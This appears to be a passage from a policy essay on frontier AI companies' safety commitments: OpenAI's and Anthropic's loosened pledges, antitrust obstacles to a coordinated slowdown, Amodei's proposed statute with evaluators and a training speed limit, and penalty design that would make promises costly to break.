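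Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman did not say who would verify the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. They also gave governments no specific role. In its earlier blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules". The two positions are compatible, but companies could carry out the November proposal without government involvement.

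### Two commitments the companies loosened

In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them. Its reasoning rests on marginal risk, the extra danger that its own model would add. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI protects few people by refusing the same help and may lose customers.

OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than its rival would prevent a downward spiral if companies could judge one another accurately, because two companies can't both be the more careful one. But people tend to overrate their own precautions. Suppose two companies make this promise, both have safeguards worth 80 points out of 100, and each underrates the other's by 10 points. Each sees its rival at 70 and cuts its own safeguards to 71. Each then sees its rival at 61 and cuts to 62, and after another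 round both are at 53, even though both followed their policy in good faith.

Anthropic's change in February 2026 was larger. Since 2023, it had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone. Anthropic also argued that its tests often did not show clearly how dangerous a model was, and that one company could not reach the highest levels of security without government help.

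In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) had already defended revising such policies. He compared early commitments to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company releases to find faults and fix them. He suggested that critics look less at how rigorous a policy is and more at how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, but his argument makes sense for tests and thresholds, which nobody knew how to design in 2023.

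It is less convincing for the pledge itself. Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to. The new condition also removes the promise in a close race, when the risk of disaster is highest in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic's defenders can reply that nine months later it delayed a training run without any pledge requiring it to. But under the new policy, an employee who wants a pause can no longer point to a written promise and has to persuade executives who want to stay ahead.

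Some companies now offer to slow down if others do. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer that expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such an offer requires nothing of the company until rivals accept it, and rivals face several obstacles to accepting it.

### Why companies struggle to promise together

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts can fine a company up to $100 million for a criminal violation, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, customers could complain that the two had conspired to withhold better products.

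Good intentions might not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978, a society of professional engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would be legal, according to The Free Press Journal.

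Lawfare recommends legal safe harbours, which would protect specified kinds of safety cooperation from antitrust lawsuits. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. A safe harbour would need to be narrow, since executives who meet to discuss a pause could also discuss prices. Congress could limit the protection to named safety measures and require an official to attend the meetings. Antitrust law is also a convenient excuse for not slowing down, since it does not stop any company from doing so alone.

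Verification is harder to fix by legislation. OpenAI published its perplexity scores partly so that companies could compare their progress, although the scores also show competitors where OpenAI stands. No comparable figures are available from other developers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Until such figures are available, a company that joined a common limit would have to take its rivals' word that they were below it.

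Some companies may carry on as before. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", or AI helping to build better AI. Google broke no promise by releasing these models, because Hassabis had endorsed a direction and the accord Google signed did not limit its pace.

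None of these arrangements include Chinese developers. If Amodei is right that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, one long pause could use up their entire lead.

### Amodei's proposed law

A law would solve some of these problems, because companies that obey the same statute don't need an agreement with one another. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency was no longer enough. The Decoder reports that the company proposed risk reports at least every six months, independent evaluators, and a system for assigning evaluators so that developers couldn't pick the most lenient one. Amodei's five principles from November go further. The table lists each principle, drawn from the accounts in Diario TI, Freedom Bunker and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), along with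 its main difficulty.

| Principle | What the law would require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A written assessment before training or internal use, as well as before release | A company could write a careful report and change nothing |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by public agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block a model | The testers need skills that AI companies pay highly for |
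| Embedded evaluators | Continuing, employee-like access | Companies want to protect trade secrets |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model helps build its successor | Foreign developers would not have to wait |
| Pacing | Proof of improved safety before a developer passes set capability thresholds | Companies have no agreed measure of capability |

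Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. The limit would give people time to study each model before it helped design the next.

thezvi supports most of the plan but doubts that the assessments and tests would have any force. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, as its real one. Companies may therefore put less into a promise once a prosecutor can enforce it.

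Amodei's critics disagree about whether he wants too much regulation or too little. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, told his followers that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also thinks companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Greg Casar, by contrast, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do it.

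Le Pogam is right that fixed costs favour large companies. If complying cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its current revenue on it, while a rival with revenue of $500 million would spend 10%. A rule that applied only at the frontier would spare most start-ups, but a small company would face the cost just as it caught up.

Other parts of the proposal don't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. The waiting period would restrain the leader most, because a follower whose model did not advance the frontier might not have to wait at all. Established companies that write their own rules usually also want protection from lawsuits and stricter state laws, but Amodei rejects both. He wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), and he does not want compliance to shield companies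 from liability. Anthropic would still gain if the law required its rivals to take precautions it already takes. That is a reason to check each rule separately and to keep Anthropic's former employees from running the agency that enforces the rules.

### What makes a promise costly to break

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if the expected penalty for breaking it is greater than the gain. If breaking it would earn *G* and the chance of getting caught is *p*, the penalty has to be more than *G*/*p*. For example, if a secret six-week head start were worth $2 billion and outsiders would discover it one time in four, the penalty would have to exceed $8 billion. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far too small to deter this, even if the state caught every offender.

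Most of the promises described here rely on embarrassment instead.

| Promise | What would break it | Who could tell | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: assist a careful project that is ahead | Unclear, because OpenAI decides which projects qualify | Almost nobody | Some criticism |
| Altman's pledge on evaluators | Giving them much less access than employees have | The evaluators | Bad press; evaluators might leave |
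| White House accord | Having no outside auditor or board committee | Auditors and officials | Bad press; an angry president |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Using a new model for capability research on day 13 | Staff and embedded evaluators | Bad press; lost trust among staff |
| A safety framework published under SB 53 | Skipping a review that the framework requires | Whistleblowers and state officials | Up to $1 million for each violation, and a lawsuit |

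The embarrassment of breaking a public commitment has not cost Anthropic much money so far. Nine months after it dropped its pause pledge, investors bought about $93.5 billion of its shares. They might have paid more if the company had kept the pledge, but nothing suggests that breaking it worried them much.

Companies could make their own commitments harder to break. A promise should name an action and a date, so that outsiders can recognise a breach, and an embedded evaluator should have the right to report breaches publicly. A company could also give six months' notice before weakening a commitment, so that staff and officials could object while the stronger rule still applied. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish changes to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days of making them, but the weaker rule may be in force by then.

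A company that wanted to make it hard to back out of a public commitment could deposit several billion dollars with an independent trustee and forfeit the money if evaluators found a breach. No frontier developer is known to have done this. Shareholders might object, but executives who fully expected to keep the commitment could reply that the money was safe.

Employees can also put pressure on their employers, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 and again in the dispute over Brockman's donations. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* could publish a yearly statement on whether each employer had kept its promises, while protecting those who signed anonymously. In July they asked only the government to act, which did not commit their employers to anything.
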